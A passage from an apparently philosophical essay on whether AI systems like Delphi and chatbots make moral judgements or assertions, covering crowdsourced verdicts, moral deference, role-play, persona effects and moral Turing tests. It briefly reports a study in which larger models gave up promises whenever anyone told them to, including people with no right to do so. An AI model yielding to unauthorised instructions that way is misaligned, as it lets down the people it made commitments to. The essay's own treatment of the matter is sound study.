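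The developers tried two remedies. They asked annotators to correct Delphi's answers to about 78,000 questions from visitors, many about race, gender and other identities, and trained a new version on the results. This reduced disagreement with the declaration from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. They also built a hybrid that combines Delphi's predictions with rules based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality, such as "do not kill". When asked about shooting a bear to save a child, the hybrid collects verdicts on the whole act, on its parts and on paraphrases of it. It then drops verdicts that conflict with the others and takes a majority vote among the rest.

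The hybrid did 3.7 per cent better than Delphi on difficult, morally charged questions and 2 per cent worse on a sample from the Norm Bank. The developers had to choose its rules, though they say their choice does not endorse Gert's theory. They scored the difficult questions by the majority vote of five annotators, so the rules raised the hybrid's score only where they brought its answers closer to people's opinions.

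### Averaging opinions

Talat and colleagues object to treating the average opinion as the correct one. When visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, their average guess was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues think morality is different because it has no single answer that anyone could check the average against.

A moral realist would say there is a right answer even if nobody can measure it, but averaging may still fail to find it. Suppose each person's guess is *t* + *b* + *e*, where *t* is the truth, *b* is a bias everyone shares and *e* is an individual error. With many guesses, the individual errors tend to cancel out and the average approaches *t* + *b*, so asking more people doesn't remove the shared bias. The visitors to the fair had little reason to share a bias about the ox, but people who grew up in the same society may well share one about the Roma.

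Averages also hide disagreement. Jiang criticised averaging in her half of *On the Outcomes of Scientific Disagreements on Machine Morality* (Jiang and Talat, 2023), a talk that looked back on the dispute. If one person condemns a lie that spares a friend's feelings and another approves of it, their average is neutral, just as it is for two people who don't care whether someone wears a blue shirt. Jiang also presented Kaleido, a later system that lists values, rights and duties that support or oppose an act. For the lie, it might list honesty on one side and the friend's well-being on the other. Its developers say that the goal is not to output a judgement.

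### Taking someone's word for it

People also adopt moral verdicts because someone else holds them, without grasping the reasons for them. Philosophers call this moral deference. In *Second-Hand Moral Knowledge* (1999), Karen Jones defends it in some cases. She describes Peter, who is helping to choose a new member of a shared house. The women in the house object to some applicants as sexist. Peter cares about sexism but is bad at noticing it, and he has learned that the women are better judges. Jones thinks he can gain moral knowledge by taking their word for it, and would be wrong to insist on seeing it for himself.

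Alison Hills (2009) is more critical in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*. Her example is Eleanor, who enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong. What Eleanor lacks is moral understanding, a grasp of why it is wrong, which Hills explains as a set of abilities. Someone with this understanding can:

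- follow another person's explanation of why eating meat is wrong, and give one in her own words;
- work out the verdict from the reasons, and find the reasons when given the verdict;
- do the same in cases that are similar but not identical.

If someone asks Eleanor about oysters, which may not feel pain, she will have to go back to her friend. Hills thinks adults normally have good reason to seek understanding rather than defer, because without understanding they cannot justify themselves to others or do the right thing for the right reasons.

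Sarah McGrath, in *The Puzzle of Moral Deference* (2009), asks why moral deference should seem odd. We readily take a stranger's word for the time of a train, so if there are moral facts, why not get them from someone who knows them? In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), she considers the difficulty of checking a supposed expert. We can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather, but we can check a moral adviser only by relying on moral opinions, our own or somebody else's. A visitor to Delphi's website had the same problem. The 92.8 per cent figure measured how often Delphi agreed with annotators, but she would need a moral view of her own to tell whether the annotators were right.

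Despite these worries, Eleanor has judged that eating meat is wrong. She believes it is wrong herself, may feel guilty the next time she eats steak, and will disagree with anyone who says eating meat is fine. A verdict can therefore be a judgement even if the person who holds it took it from someone else and cannot explain it.

Eleanor also does more than report her friend's opinion. Because she trusts her friend, she infers "It is wrong" from "My friend thinks it is wrong". She could later withdraw the conclusion and keep the report, for instance if she learned that her friend disapproves of everything enjoyable. Delphi's training did not require the step from report to verdict, because the formula favours the annotators' verdict whether or not it is right. A large model may learn things that its training did not require, but Delphi's agreement with annotators is no evidence that it learned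 to take that step.

Delphi might seem better than Eleanor at extending verdicts to new cases, but a mistake by an early version suggests that its verdicts didn't reflect the reasons behind people's. Delphi's verdict on killing a bear was "It's wrong", which changed to "It's okay" for killing a bear to save a child and back to "It's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. In a test on 259 situations, its verdicts always moved in the same direction as people's when the researchers added a detail, and in 74.5 per cent of cases they also moved by a similar amount. However, Allen and Karlan report that an early version classed violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children as wrong, although the reasons violence is wrong don't apply to mashing potatoes.

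The potato example shows that Delphi did not fully understand why violence is wrong, but that does not by itself prove that it made no judgements. Eleanor has judged that eating meat is wrong without understanding why. Delphi's short answers also gave no reasons to examine. Newer language models readily give reasons, but fluent wording does not show whether those reasons produce the verdict, which is a question of moral competence.

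### Children learn from others too

Delphi's verdicts all came from other people, but the origin of a verdict does not settle whether it is a judgement. Children learn from parents and teachers that hitting is wrong long before they can defend the claim, yet they do seem to judge. Most adults could also trace many of their moral views to what somebody told them.

However, children learn from more than verdicts. A parent who says "Don't hit your sister" usually adds that it hurts her, and the child can see her sister crying and remember being hit. Children also apply what they have learned to the people who taught them. A boy might tell his father "You shouldn't shout" and point out that his father has forbidden shouting. The boy is complaining, and he expects his father to stop.

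Suppose someone tried to teach a child morality using only the Norm Bank's 1.7 million examples, each pairing a situation with a verdict. The child might well end up making moral judgements, but she already knows what pain is like, usually dislikes seeing other people in it, and minds when someone takes her things. She would learn from the examples which acts people condemn, and because of her own concerns, she could come to judge some of those acts wrong herself. If a machine has no such concerns, we cannot assume that the same examples would have the same effect on it.

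This difference matters most if judging requires an attitude or a motive. A cognitivist may reply that a machine needs only to believe what is written on the cards. Delphi also learned from more than the cards. Its developers built it on a model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text, including explanations of why people object to things. The comparison with children shows that it is possible to learn to judge from others, but not whether any particular machine has done so.

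### From what people value to what one ought to do

Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, object to making machines ethical only by teaching them what people value. They argue that this tries to derive "ought" from "is", since facts about people's values yield no "ought" without a moral premise. For Delphi, the premise would be that whatever most annotators would call wrong is wrong, and the example of prejudice against the Roma suggests this is false.

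Kim, Hooker and Donaldson recommend a hybrid that combines moral principles, which supply the "ought", with observed facts. One of their principles, derived from Kant, is that a person's reasons for acting must be consistent with everyone who has the same reasons acting the same way. If all curious staff read files as the nurse did, patients might stop telling their doctors anything private, and the files would no longer satisfy anyone's curiosity. Whether patients would do this is a factual question that a survey could help to answer, but the answer matters morally because of the principle, not the survey.

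A defender of Delphi could weaken the premise to say that what most annotators call wrong is probably wrong, at least in familiar cases. Their verdicts would then be evidence, just as the friend's word is evidence for Eleanor. Jiang and colleagues appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 looking for moral principles by studying people's judgements. But Rawls wanted the considered judgements of competent judges, who know the relevant facts, are reasonable and sympathetic, and have nothing to gain from the verdict. An annotator who reads one line about a stranger's conduct may not meet these conditions. Either way, the weaker premise is still a moral one, so Kim, Hooker and Donaldson can accept it.

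Their argument is about what would justify a verdict, which is a different question from whether reaching that verdict counts as judging. If a man reads that most people condemn the nurse and concludes for that reason alone that she did wrong, he has reasoned badly. But he has still judged that she did wrong, and he may avoid her or report her to the hospital. People also do not always reach moral judgements by inference. Someone who sees a man kick a dog may condemn him at once, without reasoning from any premise about what people value. So even if Kim, Hooker and Donaldson are right, a machine trained on opinions might still make judgements, though the opinions alone would not justify them.

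## Whether a language model can make a claim of its own

A user describes the nurse's case to a language model, asks for an opinion and gets the reply "It was wrong." She will probably tell a friend that the model says the nurse did wrong. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that the verb "says" already treats the model as a speaker. They think fluent text easily gives readers the impression of a mind behind it, whether or not there is one. The verdict might be the model's own claim, the claim of the company that runs the model, or nobody's claim, like a sentence that ants happen to trace in the sand.

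### The marks of an assertion

To assert something is, roughly, to present it as true and take responsibility for it. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, say that people usually expect someone who asserts a claim to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain why he thinks it true, avoid contradicting it soon after, and retract it if it turns out to be unsupported. Suppose a colleague says over lunch that the nurse did wrong, and someone tells him that the neighbour had asked her to look at the file. He should then withdraw the charge or explain why it still stands. Someone who says "It was wrong" only to test a microphone doesn't have to explain himself, because he isn't asserting anything.

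Chatbots do much of what people expect of someone making a claim. A user can ask for reasons, raise an objection, and get a defence or a retraction. Williams and Bayne add that people complain when a chatbot answers a factual question falsely, but not when it writes a false sentence in a short story. The complaint makes sense only if some of the chatbot's outputs present things as facts. They also give four objections: chatbots may not understand the words, may have no beliefs or intentions, may be unable to keep track of what their hearers think, and may not be subject to the rules that govern assertion.

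A person can judge something wrong without saying so, so whether a model can assert is a separate question from whether it can judge. But a stated verdict is usually our first evidence of what someone thinks. If nobody asserted the sentence "It was wrong", we cannot infer from the words alone that anybody believes it.

A system may also know what assertion requires without asserting anything. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested models with an imaginary speaker called Robin, who could be in any of twelve states and had four possible utterances. It compared the models' answers about what Robin might say with several sets of rules. The best match was probably a rule that Robin may assert only what she believes, where reading aloud and teasing don't count as asserting. That would explain why it is odd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it". However, the result concerns only which utterances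 the models treat as available to Robin. An anthropologist can likewise work out when a village elder may pronounce a curse without ever pronouncing one.

### Playing a part

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, think a chatbot's answers are best understood as lines spoken by a character. Before the conversation, the operator inserts a hidden text that describes a helpful assistant and may include sample dialogue. The model then continues the text as such a character plausibly would. If the conversation takes a strange turn, the character can change, because the training text also contains jilted lovers and murderous robots. On their view, there is no true voice behind the characters, so the chatbot cannot literally assert a falsehood in good faith or set out to deceive.

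Their best illustration is the game of Twenty Questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier answers, but it need not have settled on any object. If the player gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot may say a piano. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may say a wardrobe, which fits the earlier answers equally well.

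We can run the same test on a moral verdict. If "It was wrong" turns into "She did nothing wrong" when the user regenerates the reply, the first verdict was as arbitrary as the piano. If the verdict stays the same across a hundred regenerations, something in the model determines it. Shanahan and colleagues use a similar test to separate invented answers from answers that reflect information stored in the model. But they would not call even a stable answer the model's belief. In their example, a model trained before the 2022 World Cup answers that France are the champions, and they describe it as playing a truthful person stuck in 2018.

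An actress playing a hospital matron also speaks lines she does not assert, but she has her own opinions about nurses. Playing a part therefore does not prevent anyone from making moral judgements. If models make none, the reason must be that there is nobody behind the part, and that claim needs support. Shanahan and colleagues support it mainly by pointing out how many characters the same model can produce. They say that they focus on models that have not yet been tuned, and that it is unclear how tuning affects their account. Developers now tune publicly used models so that they produce much the same character in most conversations. The more consistently a program produces one character's verdicts and acts on them, the less we explain by calling that character a part.

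Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues instead that the user is the one pretending. On this view, people treat a chatbot as a speaker much as children treat a cardboard box as a fire engine, and its outputs have meaning only within the pretence. Williams and Bayne object that this treats chatbots as equivalent to calculators, although chatbots seem substantively closer to human speakers. Mallory could accept that chatbots and calculators work very differently and still deny that either asserts anything.

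### Passing on what people wrote

When a photocopier copies a sermon against adultery, the copy contains the preacher's condemnation, not one made by the photocopier. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and others regard language models similarly, as a technology for passing on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this view "bibliotechnism" in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* It implies that a model's words have only derivative meaning, which comes from the people who wrote the original text.

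The obvious difficulty is that models produce sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald answer it with simple imaginary programs. One copies single words at random from human texts. If it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word has a meaning, but the sentence has none because the words were combined by chance. Another program takes a whole human sentence and replaces the name in it. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, although no person has ever thought it. The sentence gets its meaning from human writing because the program copies the name and reliably preserves the grammar of the original. In the same way, a verdict on the nurse could be a new sentence and still be second-hand, put together from many people's complaints about snooping.

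Lederman and Mahowald think new names are a problem for the view that a model's words inherit their reference from human writing. Suppose a model drafts privacy rules for a hospital, calls them the Marlow Code, and later says that a nurse broke the Marlow Code. Nobody had used that name for those rules before, so it cannot have inherited its reference from human writing. The simplest explanation may be that the model intended to name the rules and has beliefs about them. Some philosophers, known as interpretationists, hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if assuming it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should count such cases as evidence that models have these states.

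This does not show that models make moral judgements. "Wrong" is an old word, and a system that only transmits other people's claims could pass it on with its usual meaning. So someone might accept the argument about the Marlow Code and still regard the verdict on the nurse as second-hand. But if models have beliefs, a cognitivist has much less reason to doubt that they could have moral beliefs.

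Other philosophers deny that a model's outputs have even derivative meaning. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that deferring to human speakers cannot take the place of having intentions, but allows that people can learn things from the outputs. If the outputs are meaningless, a model's "It was wrong" is not even a description, and the user supplies the meaning when she reads it.

### Having something to lose

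Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for assertion. A system's outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they are meant to be true or informative, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. Butlin and Viebahn think a model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. One that developers have tuned for correctness may meet the first but still fails the second.

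Williams and Bayne explain that a sanction here is a loss of credibility, and it has three conditions. Hearers must keep track of how reliable the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions, but complaints are not bad for it, and it seems odd to say that it asserts the temperature. Butlin and Viebahn think a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something for a loss of credibility to be bad for it, and they see little reason to believe that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything.

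Moral verdicts raise a problem for the first requirement too. Developers who tune a model to give correct dates can check them against a calendar, but they have no such independent check when they reward it for moral verdicts, which is McGrath's difficulty about moral advisers. The model's job may then be to satisfy the people who rate it, as Delphi's was to match its annotators' judgements. If expressivists are right that moral claims do not describe anything, a person who says "It was wrong" would also fail the requirement, unless "descriptive" covers whatever people do when they make moral claims.

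The second requirement is more relevant to asserting than to judging. A woman who writes in a private diary that her neighbour did wrong has judged him, even though she has nothing to lose because nobody will read it. But the reason models fail the requirement may still matter for judging. A system that cares about nothing would also lack the attitude or motive that expressivists and internalists think a moral judgement needs.

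Williams and Bayne propose a compromise based on young children. A toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!" only partly understands what she is doing, and losing credibility is not bad for her in any robust sense. They call her a proto-asserter and think chatbots are proto-asserters too, though with a different mix of strengths and weaknesses. Other philosophers reply that speech acts do not come in degrees, and that a person either promises or does not.

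Williams and Bayne also suggest that "wrong" may be easier for a chatbot to understand than "red", because understanding "wrong" depends less on the senses and more on drawing the right inferences. That may be too optimistic, since someone who had never felt pain could draw the right inferences about hitting but might not understand why anyone minds being hit.

### Who answers for the verdict?

Perhaps the company that runs the model makes the claim, though this account fits a general chatbot less well than it fits some other machines. Williams and Bayne retell an example from Philip Nickel in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks the words, but he is responsible for the request. Similarly, if a police department lets a program issue traffic fines and stands behind all of them, the department has fined the driver. But nobody at the chatbot's company has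 considered the nurse or promised to stand behind whatever the chatbot outputs about her. If another user's question produced the opposite verdict, the company would have contradicted itself without knowing it. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* adds that the commitments a person takes on by speaking belong to that speaker, so it is doubtful that an owner can take them over.

In their criticism of Delphi, Talat and colleagues argue that moral judgements have no inherent use unless people can hold the agent making them to account. They mention European data-protection law, which lets people challenge automated decisions that affect their rights. A person who loses a job because of a program's decision may find nobody who can explain or defend the decision.

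This is a good objection to letting such a program decide things, but it does not show that the program has made no judgement. Suppose someone sends the hospital an unsigned letter saying that the nurse did wrong. Nobody can question the writer or hold him responsible for a false accusation, so the hospital would be right not to discipline her because of his letter. He has still judged her, but he lacks the standing to have others act on his verdict. His letter might even be useful if it mentions something the hospital had overlooked, though Talat and colleagues could say that only the information is then useful, not the verdict.

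"Answering for" a claim can mean giving reasons when someone challenges it or bearing the consequences of being wrong. Whoever wrote the unsigned letter does neither while anonymous, but could give reasons if found. A person who could never respond to any reason for or against "It was wrong" would hardly be judging, and Gibbard treats defending a norm in discussion as part of accepting it. Bearing consequences matters more to whether other people should rely on a verdict. A chatbot can produce reasons but cannot pay damages or lose its job, so it does better at giving reasons, which is the part of accountability more relevant to judging.

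A language model may not be good at recognising when it has a reason to give up a commitment. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested models in simulated workplace chats in which they had made a promise. Smaller models kept the promise even after the person they had made it to released them. Larger ones dropped it when anyone told them to, including people with no right to do so. A model that gives up a moral verdict just as readily when a user objects has not responded to a reason. The experiment only covered promises, though, and the larger models did better when the researchers gave them a rule about who may release whom.

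### Acting from a norm

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) ask whether an AI system without feelings could be a person in John Rawls's political sense. Rawls requires a person to have, among other things, a sense of justice, which is the capacity to understand principles of justice, apply them to cases, and act because of them, not merely in line with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar treat this as one instance of a general capacity to form judgements and constrain one's actions in light of moral norms. They find no conceptual reason why a system would need sentience to have this general capacity, though they do not claim that any present system has it.

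They argue that understanding and applying principles are cognitive abilities that researchers can test. Acting from a principle is harder to test because it seems to depend on an inner motive. Rawls wanted citizens to act from principle because he worried about those who obey just laws while it suits them and stop when they gain the upper hand. Such people are unreliable because their obedience depends on their circumstances, whatever they feel. So a system that kept to its principles across a very wide range of situations, including those in which breaking them would serve its aims, would have the reliability Rawls needed. Researchers could test this by putting the same system in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another, which they cannot easily do with a person.

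Reliability alone is not enough, however. A driver whose employer has fitted a speed limiter to his van never breaks the limit, even when he is late, but he does not act from respect for it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar list software that intercepts a system's forbidden actions among the mechanisms that could take the place of a human motive. Such software seems more like the limiter than like a driver who cares about pedestrians. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can reply that the limiter understands nothing, and that studies of a model's internal workings might show whether its grasp of a principle guides its conduct.

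Rawls also wanted an account of persons that people with different philosophies could share, so Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can set aside theories on which desire requires feeling. Someone asking whether a machine really judges cannot, because those theories are part of the dispute. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's argument therefore removes one quick reason for saying that a machine could never judge, but it will not persuade an internalist who thinks that motives must be felt.

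### Verdicts under an assigned persona

If a model's verdicts belong to a character, giving the model a different character should change its verdicts. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this with four models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 131 disputes between friends, partners or relatives from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. For each dispute, a model rated who was more to blame, from 1 (strongly the author of the post) to 5 (strongly the others). They chose disputes that had divided human readers, so the average human rating was 3.

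They then wrote 500 personas into the models' instructions, each with an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. GPT-4o's average rating without a persona was 2.86. With personas, the average for every group was also below 3, so every group leaned towards blaming the author. Ideology and personality made the most difference, while social class had no significant effect. Personas on the authoritarian right blamed the author most, and those on the libertarian left blamed the author least. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick showed broadly the same pattern, but Qwen3 did not share the lean towards blame.

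An assigned persona can reverse the verdict on a particular dispute even if it hardly changes the average over all 131. The researchers were able to stage debates between personas that had started with conflicting verdicts on the same dispute. Someone asking for advice about an actual quarrel cares about the verdict on that quarrel.

A model whose verdict changes with its instructions may still have a view, because the instructions also change the task. A model told to answer as a sixty-year-old authoritarian may be predicting what such a person would think, which is a description even if it is worded as a verdict. The differences between personas resembled those that psychologists find between people, as one would expect of good predictions. A drama teacher given the same instructions would also change her answers, and she might have firm views on the question that she didn't express.

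We can ask the teacher what she thinks once the lesson is over. Removing the persona from a model's instructions is not quite the same, because it leaves the assistant that developers trained the model to produce, which Shanahan and colleagues would count as another role. The tendency to blame the person posting appeared both with and without personas. It might therefore be the model's own view, but it could also come from the format, since someone who asks a forum whether he is in the wrong has already raised the possibility that he is.

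A more telling experiment would give the model something to do. Researchers could have it play an unscrupulous hospital manager, give it access to simulated patient records, and ask it for a neighbour's file. An actor in that part might say that privacy is for fools and still refuse to open a real file. If the model spoke the manager's lines but refused to open the file, and kept refusing when the researchers changed the part and the wording, that would be some evidence of a norm that does not depend on the role.

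## Moral Turing tests

Moral Turing tests compare a machine with a person. They are based on a game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer, and tries to work out which is which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted the game to morality in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000), where they described three tests.

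### Talk, conduct and comparison

In the conversation test, the interrogator may ask only about morality. If interrogators can't pick out the machine more often than chance, it counts as a moral agent by this criterion. Allen and his co-authors wanted the test to avoid disagreements about ethical standards. The interrogator only has to guess who is human, so she doesn't need to know which moral answers are right.

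To pass a moral Turing test, a machine must give answers that a person might give. Suppose the interrogator asks whether a daughter may read her dead father's love letters. A program could answer by predicting what a typical person would say. It might also have to copy people's faults, for example by contradicting itself about the letters ten minutes later. A program that describes moral views fluently could therefore pass without judging them. A machine that really did judge them might fail, because an interrogator would soon notice if it was unshakeably convinced that nobody should keep pets.

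The action test compares what a human and a machine do, rather than what they say. The interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of actions they have taken, with every clue to identity removed. One description might be "Found a wallet containing £200 and handed it in", and the other "Found a wallet containing £200, kept £20 and posted the rest to the owner". The machine passes if the interrogator cannot tell which action was the machine's.

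In this test the machine must act, though someone else can describe its actions. A program that only answers questions can't be tested this way unless its answers count as actions. But a system that describes moral claims without judging them could pass, if it were able to act, by predicting what a respectable person would do and then doing it. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* gives the example of a program that learns to trade off profit against fair dealing in a "gridworld", a simple simulated environment. Such a program might pass by treating its customers fairly, even if it couldn't describe anything, including fairness.

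Allen and his co-authors saw that a machine could fail the action test by behaving better than people, for instance by handing in every wallet with all the money inside. In their comparative test, interrogators therefore judge whether one of the two agents is less moral than the other. The machine passes if they do not rate it as less moral than the human.

The machine no longer has to seem human, but the interrogators now have to apply their own moral standards, so the test doesn't avoid disagreements about those standards. In a slaveholding town in 1850, many interrogators would have rated a machine that hid a runaway slave below a neighbour who turned him in. A machine that predicted the townspeople's opinions and acted on them would have scored higher.

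A later version asks for a choice and a reason. *Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test* (2021) builds on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that children's moral reasoning develops in stages. It tells the story of Aimer, a healthcare robot. Minho, a boy with tooth decay, asks Aimer for candy and gets it. His family disapproves, and Aimer refuses the next day. Minho then tells Aimer to fetch candy from a neighbour without anyone knowing, and Aimer refuses again. The researchers asked 422 pupils aged about ten, at three schools in Seoul, what they would do if they were Aimer. Those who would not take the neighbour's candy then chose as their reason either that stealing is not right or that the family does not want Minho to eat candy. A future healthcare robot would pass if it responded much as the children did.

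Asking for the reason improves the test, since a robot might refuse only because sugar is bad for Minho. But the form supplies both reasons, so a program that can predict which one adults prefer can select it. The story also reveals the approved choice by telling readers that Aimer refused. A robot that fills in the form has only stated what it would do.

### GPT-4 against the students

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran both an imitation test and a comparative test on OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They took ten scenarios from research on moral and conventional wrongs, including Eyal Aharoni's earlier study of prisoners. Five described harmful acts, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint or shooting a dog, and five described breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral or eating with one's fingers in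 a restaurant.

The researchers asked 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course to explain briefly why, in their opinion, each act was or was not wrong. Two trained raters picked the best student answer to each scenario for comparison with GPT-4's. GPT-4 received the same request, but with a limit of 600 characters because its initial attempts were much longer than the students' answers. The researchers kept its first answer to each scenario. They also corrected the grammar in both sets of answers and deleted phrases such as "In my opinion", which had opened almost all of GPT-4's answers.

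Asking for reasons gave readers something to compare, since nearly everyone thinks armed robbery is wrong and one-word verdicts from GPT-4 and a student would have been identical. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man and taken a hard-working person's money to feed his addiction. GPT-4 wrote that the robber had violated the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy, and that spending the money on drugs would prolong a cycle of addiction and harm.

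The researchers asked for a judgement when they asked for an opinion, but a system could have answered by collecting the objections that people usually make to robbery. The deleted phrase would not have helped readers tell a judgement from such a collection, because the wording of the question invited the phrase.

The survey sample was 299 US adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers analysed the answers of the 286 who passed attention and comprehension checks. Participants read each pair of passages side by side, without being told that a computer had produced any of them. They then answered ten questions about each pair, such as "Which responder is more morally virtuous?", by choosing one passage or stating no preference.

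Participants favoured GPT-4 on seven of the ten measures. They found its passages more intelligent, rational, fair and trustworthy, agreed with them more, and thought the writer more virtuous and a better person. The passages did not differ significantly in how compassionate, emotional or biased they seemed.

The preference for GPT-4 was widespread but mostly mild. A participant's score on each question could run from −10 (she chose GPT-4 in all ten pairs) to +10 (she chose the student in all ten). The median was −3 for intelligence, −2 for agreement and −1 for virtue. On virtue, the median participant chose GPT-4 only once more than she chose the students.

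Readers can also learn very little about a writer's virtue from a few sentences about somebody else's robbery, since a dishonest person could have written either passage. The answers to the ten questions tended to correlate (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of such consistency, was 0.82), as they would if participants formed a general impression of each passage and let it influence most of their answers.

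Only seven participants had guessed that some of the passages came from a machine. The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had produced one passage in each pair and asked which one. The typical participant got seven out of ten right, and 80 per cent got more than half right, so GPT-4 failed the imitation test, although it passed the comparative one. The share who identified the chatbot's passage ranged from 58 per cent, for a case of fire-setting, to 82 per cent, for trying on a shirt in a shop.

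Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have been able to identify GPT-4's passages because they were better than the students'. Their results cast some doubt on this, because participants preferred GPT-4's passages more strongly on the harmful acts but were slightly better at identifying them on the breaches of convention. If quality had been the main clue, we would expect identification to be better on the harmful acts. Style may have mattered more. GPT-4's passages were on average a quarter longer, and about 70 per cent of participants mentioned length. The same share mentioned word choice, though participants mentioned these clues only after learning that a computer was involved.

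The researchers do not claim that GPT-4 makes moral judgements, and they say there is reason to doubt that such models have moral intelligence. They want their colleagues to be more precise about how judging an act wrong differs from merely using moral language. GPT-4 could tell moral wrongs from conventional ones, but they note that criminal psychopaths can too. They also raise the possibility that its moral prose is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning persuasion without regard for truth. Such prose would be worse than a description, because someone describing a moral view is at least trying to describe it accurately.

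They extend the comparison with psychopaths by noting that GPT-4 scored well on rationality but not on compassion. This supports the comparison less than it seems to, because participants found neither GPT-4 nor the students more compassionate, and nobody would infer from this that the students were psychopaths.

Another reason for caution is that the comparative test Allen and his co-authors described was about what agents do, whereas these participants compared paragraphs. GPT-4 passed a version that did not assess conduct. A participant who preferred its paragraph on robbery learned nothing about whether the system would help someone commit a robbery.

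### Against a professional

The students were not trained in ethics, and Aharoni and colleagues suggested trying philosophers instead. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, which compared advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with advice from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

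The study measured perceived expertise, as its title makes clear. A reader who rates a piece of advice as correct is reporting that it seems correct to her, and she faces the difficulty Sarah McGrath raised about checking any moral adviser. Readers may give a columnist a lower rating for telling them something unwelcome, even if he is right.

Even if the model's advice was better, that would not show that the model had judged anything, just as the lower ratings of Appiah's advice do not show that he makes fewer moral judgements than GPT-4o.

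### Should a machine have to imitate people?

In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue that such a test is not enough to evaluate an autonomous system's behaviour ethically. They recommend verification instead, and say that designers should make the system transparent, so that it explicitly represents how it bases its decisions on norms.

A hospital robot might refuse to give a patient's medicine to a visitor. In an imitation test, the refusal counts in the robot's favour if a nurse would have refused too, even if the robot refused only because its gripper had jammed. With verification, an engineer could look for the norm against giving medicine to visitors, check that it produced the refusal, and check what the robot would do if the visitor were the patient's doctor.

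A defender of the Turing test can reply that no human meets this standard. Nobody can inspect a nurse's norms by opening her head, yet we don't doubt that she makes moral judgements. Turing similarly said that since nobody can feel another person's thoughts, we usually follow the polite convention that everyone thinks. It may seem unfair not to extend the same convention to machines.

But we rely on more than conversation when we credit the nurse with moral judgements. She has the same kind of brain as us, she grew up among people who praised and blamed her, and her colleagues have watched her work for years. We also distrust people who speak well about honesty but turn out to be frauds. If machines deserve the same treatment as people, we should watch what they do over a long period as well as talk to them.

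Verifying a machine's design does not show whether the machine judges. Engineers could verify the speed limiter on a van, for example, although it makes no judgements. Arnold and Scheutz are concerned with accountable design, for which an explicit norm that others can inspect is very useful. Their standard is harder to apply to language models, because developers do not write a model's norms into it as individual rules that an engineer can look up.

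In *The Moral Turing Test*, Bohn (2024) defends a behavioural test on narrower grounds, as a good sufficiency test for whether an artificial intelligence acts morally. Passing is enough to show that it does, but failing need not show that it doesn't. This answers the complaint that a machine might fail because it has unusual convictions or returns lost wallets more often than people do. It does not answer the complaint that a machine might pass by describing moral claims fluently without judging them. That complaint becomes more pressing, because a sufficiency test must not pass any machine that does not deserve to pass.

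Whether a machine has fairly passed a moral Turing test depends on what counts as acting morally. If it only means doing the right thing, a machine that reliably does so has passed fairly, whatever its reasons. If it means doing the right thing for moral reasons, reliable behaviour is not enough, because a system that only describes other people's moral opinions and follows them can also behave reliably.

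### Calling an act wrong and doing right

Thomas and Hussain (2023) argue in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* that the tests examine the wrong ability. Someone who says that Mr X did well to help Mr Y is attributing a moral predicate, "good", to an act, and may be very skilled at this without ever helping anybody. Thomas and Hussain think morality is mainly about what an agent does, so a machine that answers an interrogator's questions about Mr X has shown only that it can attribute moral predicates.

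This is a good objection to the conversation test. Thomas and Hussain also apply it to the action test, because the interrogator sees only descriptions of actions. The objection is weaker here if the machine really did the things described. A jury also works from descriptions, given by witnesses, but it convicts a man for what he did. If the descriptions only state what the machine would do, the objection applies in full.

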